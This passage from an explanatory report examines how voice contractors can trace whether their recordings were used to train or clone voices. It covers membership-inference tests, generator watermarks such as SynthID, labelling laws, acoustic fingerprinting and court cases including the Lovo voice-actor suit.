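The problem is much easier if the developer cooperates. In *DualMark*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a sound generator so that its output carries one mark for the model and another for the source of the training data. In tests that treated each of ten music genres as a separate source, the AUC for recognising the source was 0.92. A contractor could ask for these marks in a licence, but a developer who uses the files without permission has no reason to add them.

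### Testing a speech generator without a watermark

Another approach, membership inference, tests a model's behaviour to try to establish whether particular data was used to train it. These tests usually check whether the model handles that data with more confidence, or reproduces it more closely, than comparable data it wasn't trained on. They don't need a watermark, so a contractor can apply them to files delivered years ago.

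Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, tested three speech generators after fine-tuning them on 3,000 or 5,000 clips. To check whether a model was trained on a particular recording, the auditor gives it that recording as the voice sample and its transcript as the text. Any good cloning model will produce a similar voice, but a model trained on the recording tends to reproduce its pauses, pitch and other details more closely.

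It is easier to tell whether the model trained on a particular speaker. Using three recordings of each speaker, Cai and colleagues obtained an AUC of at least 0.84 for every model and nearly 1 in the best cases. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, they recognised 85% of the speakers in the training set at a 1% false-positive rate, and about 95% with seven to nine recordings.

This result can support a narrator's claim that a developer used her voice, but it doesn't show that the developer used the contractor's files. The test checks for her voice, which the developer may have obtained from her published audiobooks or her work for another firm. To link a model to a particular delivery, the contractor has to test individual recordings.

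That test is weaker, and the auditor must know which public model the developer started from and fine-tune a copy of it on other speech to learn how training changes the output. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, the test recognised 28% of the training recordings with a 1% false-positive rate. It did better with recordings longer than five seconds (40%) and those with little silence (41%). It also worked when all the recordings came from speakers in the training set, so it isn't just recognising the voice.

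A detection rate of 28% is poor for one file but could give convincing evidence about a whole delivery. A contractor testing 1,000 recordings would expect about 10 alarms if the developer had used none of them and about 280 if it had used them all.

However, Cai and colleagues drew each fine-tuning set from fewer than 50 speakers, so every speaker had a substantial share. The results don't cover the original training of a large model, where one contractor's recordings might be a tiny fraction of the data. A developer can also defend against the test by limiting how much the model learns from any one recording and adding noise during training. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.54, although the method usually lowers the quality of the generated speech.

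### A speech recogniser produces no sound

Many contractors record speech to train speech recognisers, which output text. Text can't carry an audio watermark, even one designed to survive model training. People are also unlikely to notice misuse by chance, because a transcript contains no voice to recognise.

Membership inference can work on text output, and researchers had applied it to speech recognisers before 2026. But Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AudioTrace* that such tests typically assume the auditor knows the text the developer paired with each recording. Their own test, published in November 2026, needs only the recording. It is for audio language models, which can transcribe a recording, describe it and answer questions about it.

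Sun and colleagues collected 1,285 recordings from YouTube videos published in 2026 and fine-tuned three older models on 640 of them, chosen at random. AudioTrace prompts the suspect model to write and then answer 30 questions about a recording, and to transcribe and describe it. If the model produces its wording with unusually high confidence, it may have been trained on the recording.

The difference was small, with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. At a 5% false positive rate, AudioTrace identified between 6% and 10% of the training recordings. Sun and colleagues describe its scores as statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

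The test did far better with the questions and answers from the training data, reaching an AUC of 0.82 and a detection rate above 40%. This could help a contractor who delivers transcripts with the speech, since the contractor knows at least some of the text the developer is likely to have used. But the experiment used questions and answers, so it doesn't show that transcripts would help as much. Part of the improvement remained when loud noise covered the recording, so some of it came from the model's memory of the text alone.

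Running the recordings through the neural codec DAC made practically no difference to AudioTrace. The test relies on the recording's content rather than a hidden signal, so it still works after processing that erases many watermarks.

### Holding some recordings back

Even a weak test can be useful if the contractor prepares for it before delivery. The contractor could record more sentences than the client ordered and withhold a random selection. The withheld recordings would have the same narrator, microphone and room as the delivered ones, but no developer could have trained on them. If a model later responds differently to the two groups, training on the delivered recordings is a good explanation.

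Suppose the contractor has 1,000 delivered and 1,000 withheld recordings and tests them with AudioTrace at a 5% false positive rate. On two of the three models, the detection rate was about 10%, so the contractor would expect about 100 alarms in the delivered group and 50 in the withheld group. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 attempts. On the third model, the contractor would expect 57 alarms in the delivered group and 50 in the withheld group, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

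The random choice is essential. If the contractor compared delivered recordings with ones made a year later, a new microphone or a different kind of script could produce the same gap. Sun and colleagues checked for such differences by training simple classifiers to tell their two groups apart without using the models. The classifiers were right only 51% to 53% of the time, so the groups were nearly indistinguishable.

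A contractor with several clients could also withhold a different random selection of recordings from each. If a model shows signs of having been trained on recordings that only one client received, that points to that client's copy, much as a watermark code would. This method doesn't alter the sound, and a codec can't remove it. But it needs many recordings, and none of these studies tested it on a model in which the contractor's files were a small share of the training data.

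The contractor also needs access to the suspect model. AudioTrace works best with the probability of each word in the answer, which a commercial service may not reveal. Without those probabilities, Sun and colleagues had to compare repeated answers to the same question. They tested this on only one model and got an AUC of at most 0.54. If a company uses its recogniser only internally, the contractor can't query it.

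## SynthID at ElevenLabs: watermarks in commercial use and the search for copies

Since June 2026, ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech and voice cloning, has been adding a watermark to audio that its customers generate. The watermark, SynthID, was developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI and the music generator Suno have announced similar measures. If a narrator suspects that her voice has been cloned because she hears a clip in which she seems to say something she never recorded, that clip may therefore carry a watermark. Because these watermarks come from the company that runs the generator rather than from the contractor, they are limited in what they can show.

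### What ElevenLabs marks and who can check

ElevenLabs started by adding SynthID watermarks to text-to-speech audio made by free users. It planned to extend them to all paid tiers, and to music, sound effects and dubbing, during July 2026, according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*. Nothing its customers generated before June 2026 has the watermark. Output from other companies' models used through ElevenLabs generally has no watermark either, according to *Audio detector*, a page of ElevenLabs' documentation.

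In the company's announcement, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher describes the watermark as an inaudible pattern that is different in every file. It is supposed to survive trimming, compression, speed changes and conversion to another file type. Speed is the most striking item on this list, because O'Reilly and colleagues found that even small speed changes usually defeated AudioSeal and WavMark. But Fletcher gives no detection rates and does not say how large a speed change SynthID withstands. The list also leaves out neural codecs, noise removers and re-recording through a loudspeaker, which defeat many other watermarks.

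Fletcher adds that nobody can copy the watermark onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate, but the announcement describes no test of this claim. A forged watermark could harm a narrator by making her genuine recording look synthetic. ElevenLabs can keep its generator private to avoid the forgery problem that AudioSeal's public generator creates.

Anyone who signs in can upload a clip to ElevenLabs' free Audio Detector. The detector looks for the watermark and, if it finds none, runs an older classifier, which estimates from the sound alone whether ElevenLabs generated the clip. The detector reports a positive result if either check is positive. A narrator should find out which check produced the result, because the classifier only makes a statistical guess.

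ElevenLabs says that, on unmodified files, its classifier recognises 80% of ElevenLabs clips (recall) and that 99% of its positive results are correct (precision). Precision depends on what share of the tested files came from ElevenLabs. If the company tested 1,000 of its own clips and 1,000 others, the classifier would have recognised 800 of the ElevenLabs clips and wrongly flagged about 8 of the others. If someone then ran it on 10,000 files, of which only 100 came from ElevenLabs, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag about 80 more, so about half of its positive results would be wrong.

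Companies that use SynthID cannot necessarily read each other's marks. In August 2026, Google's own SynthID checkers in Gemini, Search and Chrome could not yet detect the watermark in ElevenLabs audio, according to ElevenLabs. In late November, the company still stated in its documentation that no other platform could detect it.

### OpenAI and Suno

The measures OpenAI announced in May 2026 covered only images. They combined Content Credentials, SynthID and a public checking tool, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). On 31 July, the company extended SynthID and the checking tool to supported audio from ChatGPT and its developer API.

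OpenAI checks audio only for SynthID, according to its developer guide *Content provenance*. A positive result can include the model and the time of generation, but either may be missing. The API accepts clips of up to 60 seconds, so checking a ten-minute podcast episode takes at least ten uploads. Strict rate limits make it unsuitable for scanning large collections. OpenAI's zero-data-retention option does not cover these checks, which matters to a contractor with unpublished recordings.

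OpenAI warns developers not to infer an account or individual creator from a result. It also warns that a negative result proves little, because the watermark may have degraded, the clip may come from an older OpenAI model, or another company's model may have generated it.

Suno generates songs, so it is less likely to affect a narrator than a singer. In August 2026, it announced that it would watermark its songs and help people recognise them on other platforms. It also mentioned fingerprinting and limits on downloads, but Engadget's *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* calls the details vague.

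### What a generator's watermark leaves open

Suppose the narrator's voice turns up in an advertisement for a product she has never heard of, and ElevenLabs' detector finds the watermark. She now has good evidence that an ElevenLabs system generated the speech. Other questions remain:

| Question | What the watermark can show |
|---|---|
| Which company's system generated the clip? | The company, if it marks its output and the mark survives |
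| Who used the system? | Nothing directly, though the company may be able to look it up |
| Whose voice does the clip imitate? | Nothing |
| Whose recordings trained the model? | Nothing |
| Did a client share the contractor's file? | Nothing |

ElevenLabs' records may be more useful than the watermark. Fletcher says the company can trace content back to the user who generated it. If that user uploaded a voice sample and ElevenLabs still has it, the contractor could compare it with its own recordings or check it for the contractor's own watermark. The narrator can't search those records herself, so she needs the company's cooperation or a court order.

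The watermark is also not evidence of misuse. If a client has permission to dub the narration into Spanish and uses ElevenLabs to do it, the dubbed version should carry the mark. If another client sells the original narration without permission, the copy has no such mark, because no generator was involved. Someone who clones the voice with an open model on their own computer may also be able to switch off any watermarking.

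In the announcement, Fletcher suggests that creators might one day embed their own information in their work and use it to find copies on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Such a mark could cover human recordings and would be much closer to what a contractor needs.

### The labelling laws in force

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones had until 2 December, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

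In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. For audio, it asks for signed, time-stamped metadata and an inaudible watermark, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). It also asks for a detector that is generally free to use. Companies can choose another approach but must show that it works as well.

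Someone with a clip of unknown origin may currently have to try each company's detector in turn. Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) call this the worst case for compatibility in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the Commission. Companies that sign the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work together, for example through a standard API or a shared detector. Google has signed, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

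None of this requires anyone to mark a human narration. Article 50(2) also exempts AI tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the original. Serra and colleagues would count noise reduction as standard editing, and a cloned voice that attributes new statements to someone as a substantial alteration. Article 50 separately requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with limited exceptions. Under the Code, the disclosure should be a plain-language disclaimer at the start of the audio, but it need not identify the recordings used to create the voice.

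California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It originally applied only to generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that an amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September, so the law now covers nearly any generative AI system that the public can use in California.

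The companies behind these systems must include a hidden disclosure in audio, images and video where technically feasible. Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the disclosure gives the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. It does not have to mention the speaker or the training recordings. The company must also offer a free checking tool, but the tool may not reveal anyone's personal information without their consent, so it would not normally identify the user.

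A narrator can't collect the penalties herself. An earlier amendment, AB 853, sets them at $5,000 per violation and leaves lawsuits to the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

### What platforms will have to preserve

AB 853 also requires large platforms to preserve some provenance data, but only from 1 January 2027. The duty covers social media, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and let users inspect it. Where technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly stripping it from uploaded files.

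This could help the contractor's Content Credentials survive an upload, though perhaps not in full. The law protects digital signatures and "system provenance data", which cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user. A manifest may therefore lose a narrator's name or a client's code.

A private watermark probably gets no protection, because it does not follow a widely adopted standard. Even if it did, a platform that damages the watermark while re-encoding a file, without knowing the watermark is there, does not knowingly strip it.

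California will extend its rules to human recordings in 2028. Manufacturers of new phones, voice recorders and other recording devices will have to embed a hidden disclosure by default, where feasible. The disclosure is meant to give the device's name and version and the time of recording. That could help a contractor show when it made a recording, but not who was speaking or what the client was allowed to do with it. It is less clear whether the rule will cover a studio microphone connected to a computer.

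### How fingerprinting finds an unmarked copy

Labelling laws do little to help a contractor find copies of an ordinary human recording. Acoustic fingerprinting is better suited to this, and many systems work as follows:

1. The software calculates a spectrogram and picks out its peaks, the points in time and frequency where the sound is stronger than its surroundings.
2. It converts the relative positions of small groups of peaks into short numbers.
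3. It stores these numbers in a database, along with the name of the recording and the time at which each group occurs.
4. When someone submits an unknown clip, the software repeats the process and looks for matching numbers. If many of them point to the same recording, with the same spacing in time, the clip probably comes from it.

The peaks tend to survive compression and background noise because they are stronger than the sound around them. Newer systems use neural networks trained on deliberately damaged recordings. Serra and colleagues found that each network they reviewed had been trained on only some kinds of damage. One was trained on changes of pitch and tempo, for example, and others mainly on noise and room acoustics. A contractor should therefore test a service with the edits its clients are likely to make.

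Platforms can run such a search on every upload. YouTube's Content ID compares new videos with reference files supplied by rights holders, and Audible Magic sells fingerprinting as a service. According to Serra and colleagues, music recognition systems can identify a song from a few seconds of audio in collections of up to a billion songs, which is far larger than a contractor's catalogue would be.

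Authorised uses also produce matches. If a client has paid to use the narration in an advertisement, every upload of that advertisement will match. The contractor therefore needs to keep an up-to-date list of permitted uses, or it may send complaints to its own customers.

### Why a cloned voice escapes the search

A fingerprint describes one performance, including its words, its timing and the pitch of each syllable. When a clone speaks a new sentence, the peaks fall in different places, even if every listener recognises the voice. The narrator's second reading of a script will generally not match the fingerprint of the first either.

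Serra and colleagues suggest a use for this limitation. A parliament could fingerprint all its official recordings so that anyone could check whether a disputed clip of a debate came from the archive. Similarly, if a client claims that a sentence came from the delivered narration, the contractor can search its archive of deliveries. If there is no match, the sentence may be synthetic, but it is also possible that the archive is incomplete or that heavy editing prevented a match.

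To find clones, a platform has to compare voices instead of recordings. Speaker recognition software does this by reducing each clip to a list of numbers that describes the voice. People who sound alike get similar lists, so a search of millions of clips would also return many clips of other people.

In September 2024, YouTube announced technology within Content ID to find AI-generated imitations of its partners' singing voices. In October 2025, it began offering likeness detection to creators in its partner programme, but that tool looked for faces. YouTube did not offer a search for an ordinary narrator's speaking voice in either announcement.

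### Scanning ten million clips

A contractor that has watermarked its deliveries could scan public audio for its own mark. San Roman and colleagues found that AudioSeal's detector takes roughly 3 milliseconds per short clip. At that speed, scanning ten million clips would take about eight hours, but dealing with the false alarms would take much longer.

If the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked clips, the scan produces

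10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000

false alarms. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 1,667 hours, or nearly 42 working weeks of 40 hours. To reduce the number to 100, the contractor would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Demonstrating such a low rate would take more than 300,000 unmarked clips without a single false alarm.

Requiring an exact match with a client's code is more effective. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit codes, so if unmarked clips produce random bits, the expected number of accidental matches with one particular code is

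10,000,000 / 65,536 ≈ 153

The number rises again if the contractor looks for any of 200 clients' codes. The table also shows the result of requiring a clip to both pass the 1% threshold and match a code, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

| Condition for an alarm | Expected false alarms in 10 million unmarked clips |
|---|---|
| Detector reports a watermark | 100,000 |
| Exact match with one 16-bit code | 153 |
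| Exact match with any of 200 16-bit codes | 30,518 |
| Watermark reported and match with one 16-bit code | 1.5 |
| Watermark reported and match with any of 200 16-bit codes | 305 |
| Exact match with any of 200 32-bit codes | 0.5 |

Real detectors may be less regular than this, because some codes match by accident more often than others. With WavMark, these include codes with many zeros. Before assigning codes to clients, the contractor can run the detector on a large collection of unmarked speech and avoid the codes that come up most often.

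A search that accepted one wrong bit would find more genuine copies, but accidental matches with a single 16-bit code would rise from 153 to about 2,600, because 17 readings would count as a match instead of one.

Searching by fingerprint first is usually better. If this reduces the ten million clips to 40 copies of the narration, the contractor can then read the watermark in each to see which client's copy it came from. Even if all 40 watermarks were unreadable and produced random bits, the expected number of accidental matches with any of the 200 clients would be about 0.12. The contractor also avoids listening to thousands of unrelated clips, although a fingerprint search can miss a short or heavily edited excerpt that still contains a readable watermark.

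### Private archives and training sets

All these calculations assume that the contractor can get the clips. A web crawler can't reach private files, such as an unfinished video project or a recording one employee sends another. It may also miss the narration in a paid online course, even if thousands of people have listened to it.

Training sets are harder still to search. A company can sell thousands of hours of speech by giving the buyer access to private storage, without publishing a list of the recordings. The buyer may convert the speech into codebook entries, train a model and delete the audio, so there may be no copy left to scan by the time the model is available to the public. The labelling duties in the EU and California apply to what a generator produces and what platforms distribute, and give the contractor no right to search a private collection.

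The owner of a collection can still search it for copies. If a buyer of speech data wants to avoid unlicensed speech, a contractor could give it fingerprints of the contractor's recordings, which the buyer could search for without receiving the audio. For a less cooperative client, the contractor could include a right to an independent audit in the agreement. But the client may still decide which folders the auditor sees, so an audit that finds nothing cannot rule out a copy elsewhere.

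## Court cases: how speakers learned that their voices had been reused

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage discovered by chance that a client had cloned their voices. On 11 July 2023, they listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating part of it, although he had never recorded those words. They later sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voice-overs, in a federal court in New York.

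Oetken (2025) decided in *Opinion and Order* which of the plaintiffs' claims could go ahead. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' account is true, so most of the facts in the opinion are allegations that no court has yet tested.

### What the actors delivered

Lovo approached both actors on Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace, from accounts that did not mention the company. In October 2019, a user called "tomlsg", who the actors say was Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee, asked Sage to record what he described as test scripts for radio ads. He assured her that the recordings were for internal use only, and she delivered them for $400.

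In May 2020, "User25199087" hired Lehrman to record scripts for research and, at his request, guaranteed that the recordings would be used for nothing else. Lehrman then delivered 104 recordings for $1,200, according to *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), a brief by the actors' law firm, Pollock Cohen.

Lovo later sold a clone of Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Kyle Snow was the default voice in Lovo's software from 2021 to September 2023, so customers may have used it in thousands of projects. Even so, Lehrman did not hear the podcast until more than three years after he delivered his recordings.

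Lovo also used one of Sage's recordings. In a 2020 investor pitch, it played the recording next to the clone to show how similar they were, then posted the pitch on YouTube. Sage did not know about the presentation either until she began looking into the company in 2023.

### From the podcast to the Fiverr files

Friends and colleagues also thought the podcast voice was Lehrman's. But a listener can't tell which recordings a clone was made from, and Lehrman's television and film work could also have been the source. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. That led the actors to Lovo's website and YouTube videos, where they found both clones.

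Lovo itself provided the clearest link between the clones and the Fiverr recordings. After the actors' lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter on 18 August 2023, Lovo replied that it had created both characters from the recordings it had bought on Fiverr. Its lawyers also identified User25199087 as a Lovo employee. Lovo said that it had permission, that sales of the two voices were negligible and that it had removed them. The actors dispute this and allege that the voices remained available.

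Without that reply, Lehrman could have shown that the voice strongly resembled his and that he had delivered recordings to an anonymous buyer, but he would have had little to connect Lovo with those recordings. Sage had better evidence, because the presentation on YouTube contained one of the recordings she had sold on Fiverr.

### Reusing a recording and imitating a voice

The actors accused Lovo of infringing their copyright in three ways, and Oetken treated each one differently.

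| What Lovo allegedly did | Does it use the actor's recording? | Copyright claim after July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Played Sage's recording to investors and in marketing | Yes | Survived |
| Trained its voice generator, Genny, on the recordings | Yes, but customers never hear them | Dismissed, with permission to file a fuller version |
| Sold new speech in the cloned voices | No | Dismissed |

US copyright law protects the sounds in a recording but allows others to imitate them in a new recording. A clone that speaks new sentences in Lehrman's voice is therefore not a copy of his recordings under this law, even if it sounds just like him.

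New York's Civil Rights Law prohibits the use of a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Oetken concluded that this covers AI clones and let the claim under this law proceed. The claim depends on whether people can recognise the actor, so it doesn't require proof of which recordings Lovo used.

The breach of contract claim also survived. The recordings do matter to this claim, because the promises on Fiverr concerned those particular files. Lovo argued that the agreements were invalid because New York requires a written contract for promises that can't be completed within a year. Oetken found that the chat messages could plausibly serve as one, even though Lovo's agents had used screen names. Contractors therefore have reason to keep ordinary messages about permitted uses.

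Oetken also allowed a claim under New York's consumer protection law to proceed. Lovo had promised its subscribers full commercial rights to the voices, which it may not have been able to give. He dismissed the claims for trademark infringement, false advertising and fraud, among others.

The actors could have lost some of these claims because they discovered the use late. They had three years to sue for copyright infringement from when they discovered it or should have discovered it. Under the Civil Rights Law they had only one year, which normally starts when the material first appears, whether or not the speaker knows about it. The Civil Rights Law claim survived because Lovo's software kept producing new clips, and each could plausibly count as a new publication. A narrator who finds a single old advertisement in her voice might be too late to bring the same claim.

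### The claim about training

At first, the actors said that Lovo had used their recordings to train Genny, but they did not explain what training involves. Oetken acknowledged that software is hard to describe without inspecting it, but he still wanted more detail.

The actors filed a new version of their complaint on 31 July 2025. They allege that Lovo converted the recordings into spectrograms and used them to train a neural network that links text to the characteristics of a voice. They say the software then generated speech, compared it with the originals and adjusted itself, copying the recordings hundreds of thousands of times or more in the process. Pollock Cohen adds that Lovo built a separate network for each of the two voices.

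Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replies that the actors took this description from two blog posts, and that neither post shows that Lovo works this way. It also argues that a spectrogram is a chart of a recording, and that making one doesn't copy the sounds. Lovo adds that any copying was too slight to matter and was in any case fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. The actors compare making a spectrogram to converting an analogue recording to digital, which doesn't end the recording's copyright protection.

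The actors have the better argument on the technical point. Software, including many speech generators, can turn a detailed spectrogram into recognisable speech, so such a spectrogram is much closer to a recording than an ordinary chart is. However, converting a recording into a spectrogram can discard some of the sound, and the court must decide whether the result legally counts as a copy.

Lovo had already said that the clones came from these recordings, so a watermark would not have settled this dispute. The actors lacked information about what Lovo's software did with the recordings.

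Before the court could rule, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Oetken paused the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on the training claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, so the actors may recover little even if they win. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of copyright suits against AI companies, still included the case on 31 August 2026.

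### Nine technology companies in Chicago

Lehrman and Sage knew which files they had delivered and eventually learned who had bought them. A group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators is in a weaker position. They accuse nine companies of training AI on their recordings without consent: Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The plaintiffs include the journalists Carol Marin and Robin Amer, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026).

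The plaintiffs rely mainly on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act and do not rely on copyright. The act requires companies to inform people and get their consent before collecting biometric data. Penalties are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

The American Bazaar does not describe how any of the plaintiffs learned that a company had used their recordings, or mention any of them recognising their own voice in a clip. Apple's lawyers have objected to this gap, writing that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet" and that this is no reason to infer that Apple trained on them. Meta says the claim against it is incorrect.

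In late July 2026, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the suits against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). These are probably two of the nine Chicago cases, since both reports include audiobook narrators among the plaintiffs and Alphabet owns Google. As of 21 August, the nine cases were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all.

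Apple's objection is partly reasonable. A public recording is available to every developer, so its availability doesn't show which of them used it. But companies usually keep their training data secret, and a speaker whose voice is one of thousands in a training set may never hear anything recognisable from the finished model.

### David Greene and Kenjiro Tsuda

David Greene, a former host at the US radio network NPR, is suing Google over a synthetic voice in NotebookLM, a tool that can turn documents into podcast-style conversations. A California judge has overruled Google's demurrer, a request to end a case by arguing that the complaint has no legal basis even if its facts are true. Coats (2026) reported the decision on 29 October in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*.

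The case can therefore continue, but the ruling doesn't establish that Google used Greene's recordings. A synthetic voice might resemble his because the developer trained on his broadcasts, or because it trained on another speaker who sounds like him. Listeners can't reliably tell which from the synthetic voice.

The Japanese voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda has won recognition of a right to his voice. An anonymous TikTok account called "Nanami", the name of one of his best-known characters, had posted more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal, narrated in a deep voice like his. By November 2025, the account had more than 200,000 subscribers. Tsuda demanded that TikTok delete the videos.

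His reported evidence was that viewers often remarked on the similarity and that the account's picture also looked like the character. TikTok called the narration a "generic male voice" and said that any similarity was subjective, according to The Straits Times' *Japanese anime actor fights TikTok over AI voice cloning* (2026). No report of the case identifies the recordings, if any, that the account's operator used to make the voice.

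On 30 September 2026, the Tokyo District Court ruled that using the voice with the obvious intention of exploiting its commercial appeal infringed Tsuda's publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their identity. Yamaguchi reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* that this was Japan's first such ruling on a voice. However, the court dismissed Tsuda's demand for deletion because the account had already closed.

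In this respect, Tsuda's case resembles the Civil Rights Law claim in New York. That law protects a recognisable voice, so the speaker doesn't have to trace a recording. This helps a well-known actor far more than a narrator whose voice few people could identify.

### Could a watermark or a manifest have helped?

Oetken's account of the facts doesn't mention a watermark or a manifest, and neither does the coverage of the other cases. AudioSeal and the C2PA standard did not yet exist when Lehrman and Sage delivered their recordings.

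A watermark would have been most useful for Sage's recording on YouTube. The video contained her actual performance, so a fingerprint search or a watermark scan could have found it years earlier if the clip was long enough and the service covered that video. Once she had found it, she could identify the recording by comparing it with her own, without needing a watermark.

To trace the clones, she and Lehrman would have needed a watermark that survives training. LambdaMark's tests suggest such a watermark might have worked, though Lovo's system may have behaved differently. In those tests, 100 marked clips were enough to leave a detectable watermark in the output of one speech generator. Lehrman delivered 104 recordings, which Lovo allegedly used to build a separate network for his voice.

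Even a perfectly readable code would have identified the buyer only as "User25199087", because Lehrman did not know that he was dealing with Lovo. A payload records what the contractor knows about the buyer at delivery, so a contractor who plans to trace leaks should establish the client's legal name before assigning a code.

A manifest could have carried a notice that the recordings were for research only. The actors already had that promise in the chat messages, but the notice could still have been useful inside Lovo, where an engineer who received the files might never have seen the messages. The clones would not have carried the notice, because a generator doesn't copy a manifest from its training files into its output.

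In the Chicago case, a watermark that survives training could help answer Apple's objection, but only for recordings watermarked before publication. For older recordings, the plaintiffs could try membership inference, although it may not work on models trained on thousands of voices.

Watermarking would have helped Tsuda less. A watermark that survives zero-shot cloning could have shown that the voice came from one of his recordings, countering the claim that it was generic. But anyone can take a sample from a broadcast anime series, so the studio would have had to mark every episode. The marks that companies add to their generators' output would not have helped, since the defence did not deny that the voice was synthetic.

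### Limits on use and on passing files on

A contract largely determines what a contractor can do after finding out that a recording has been reused. Fiverr's basic rights for voice-over work let a buyer use a recording forever and "for any purpose except for commercials, radio, television and internet commercial spots". These exceptions don't include training a voice generator, so Lovo argued that the clause allowed it. Judge Oetken let the actors' claim go ahead because their chat messages had plausibly set narrower limits.

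A contractor should therefore mention training and cloning by name and check who will own the copyright. Fiverr's terms transfer it to the buyer by default, although Oetken thought the voice-over clause plausibly overrode this. A contractor who has transferred the copyright would normally have only the contract to rely on.

Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a model for limiting how files are passed on. Under this article, a firm that processes personal data on another's behalf "shall not engage another processor without prior specific or general written authorisation" and must impose the same data-protection duties on any subcontractor. The article usually doesn't cover a client that buys a narration for its own purposes, but a contractor can write a similar rule into the agreement and require the client to keep a list of everyone who receives the files.

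Such a clause binds only those who agree to it. If the client breaches the agreement by selling the narration to another company, the contractor has a contract claim against the client but generally none against the buyer. A contractor that kept the copyright may still have a copyright claim against the buyer. The contractor also has to discover the sale and then show which client the recording came from.

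### Audits and deletion

Article 28 also requires the processing firm to allow audits, "including inspections", and to delete or return the data when its work ends, unless the law requires the firm to keep the data. A contractor could ask for the same rights and for written confirmation that the client has deleted the files. The Illinois law in the Chicago cases similarly requires companies to have a written policy on when and how they will destroy biometric data.

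An audit can check only what the auditor can access, and anyone who receives a confirmation of deletion largely has to trust the client. Lovo, for example, wrote that it had removed the two cloned voices, while the actors allege that they could still find them. Copies may also remain in backups.

Deleting the recordings doesn't remove the voice from a model already trained on them. If a contractor wants the client to delete the model too, or stop offering the voice, the agreement has to require it. A client's bankruptcy makes any such promise harder to enforce, because a trustee takes control of the company's assets and the contractor may have to compete with other creditors.

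Deletion can also destroy evidence, so a contractor who suspects misuse should ask the client to preserve the files, access logs and training records, and request deletion only after the dispute is over.

### Letters and court-ordered disclosure

In August 2023, Lehrman and Sage's lawyers sent Lovo a letter, and in response the company confirmed where the voice clones came from. Such a letter costs little compared with a lawsuit, but a company can ignore it or deny its claims.

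In a US lawsuit, each side can use a process called discovery to demand relevant documents and data from the other, including sound recordings, and the court can enforce the demand. Discovery can reach private folders that web crawlers can't. A contractor who has kept hashes of the delivered files can ask the company to search its storage for exact matches. Ordinary software can do this without anyone listening to the audio. The search would miss re-encoded copies, so the request should also cover purchase records and lists of the recordings used for training.

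Discovery often comes too late to help a speaker write the complaint. In January 2025, Oetken partly suspended discovery while he considered Lovo's first motion to dismiss, so the actors had to describe Lovo's training process without its internal records. The Chicago plaintiffs face a similar problem because they need facts about each company's training data to avoid dismissal, and the companies hold most of those facts.

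Imperfect technical evidence could help a claim survive a motion to dismiss. In federal court, the claim has to be plausible at that stage, which is a much lower standard than winning at trial. A membership inference test that flags far more of a contractor's delivered recordings than of similar withheld ones wouldn't prove the whole case, but it would give a judge a specific reason to infer that a developer had trained on the delivered recordings. The courts did not consider such evidence in any of the rulings described here, so it is uncertain how they would treat it.

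### Data-protection access requests

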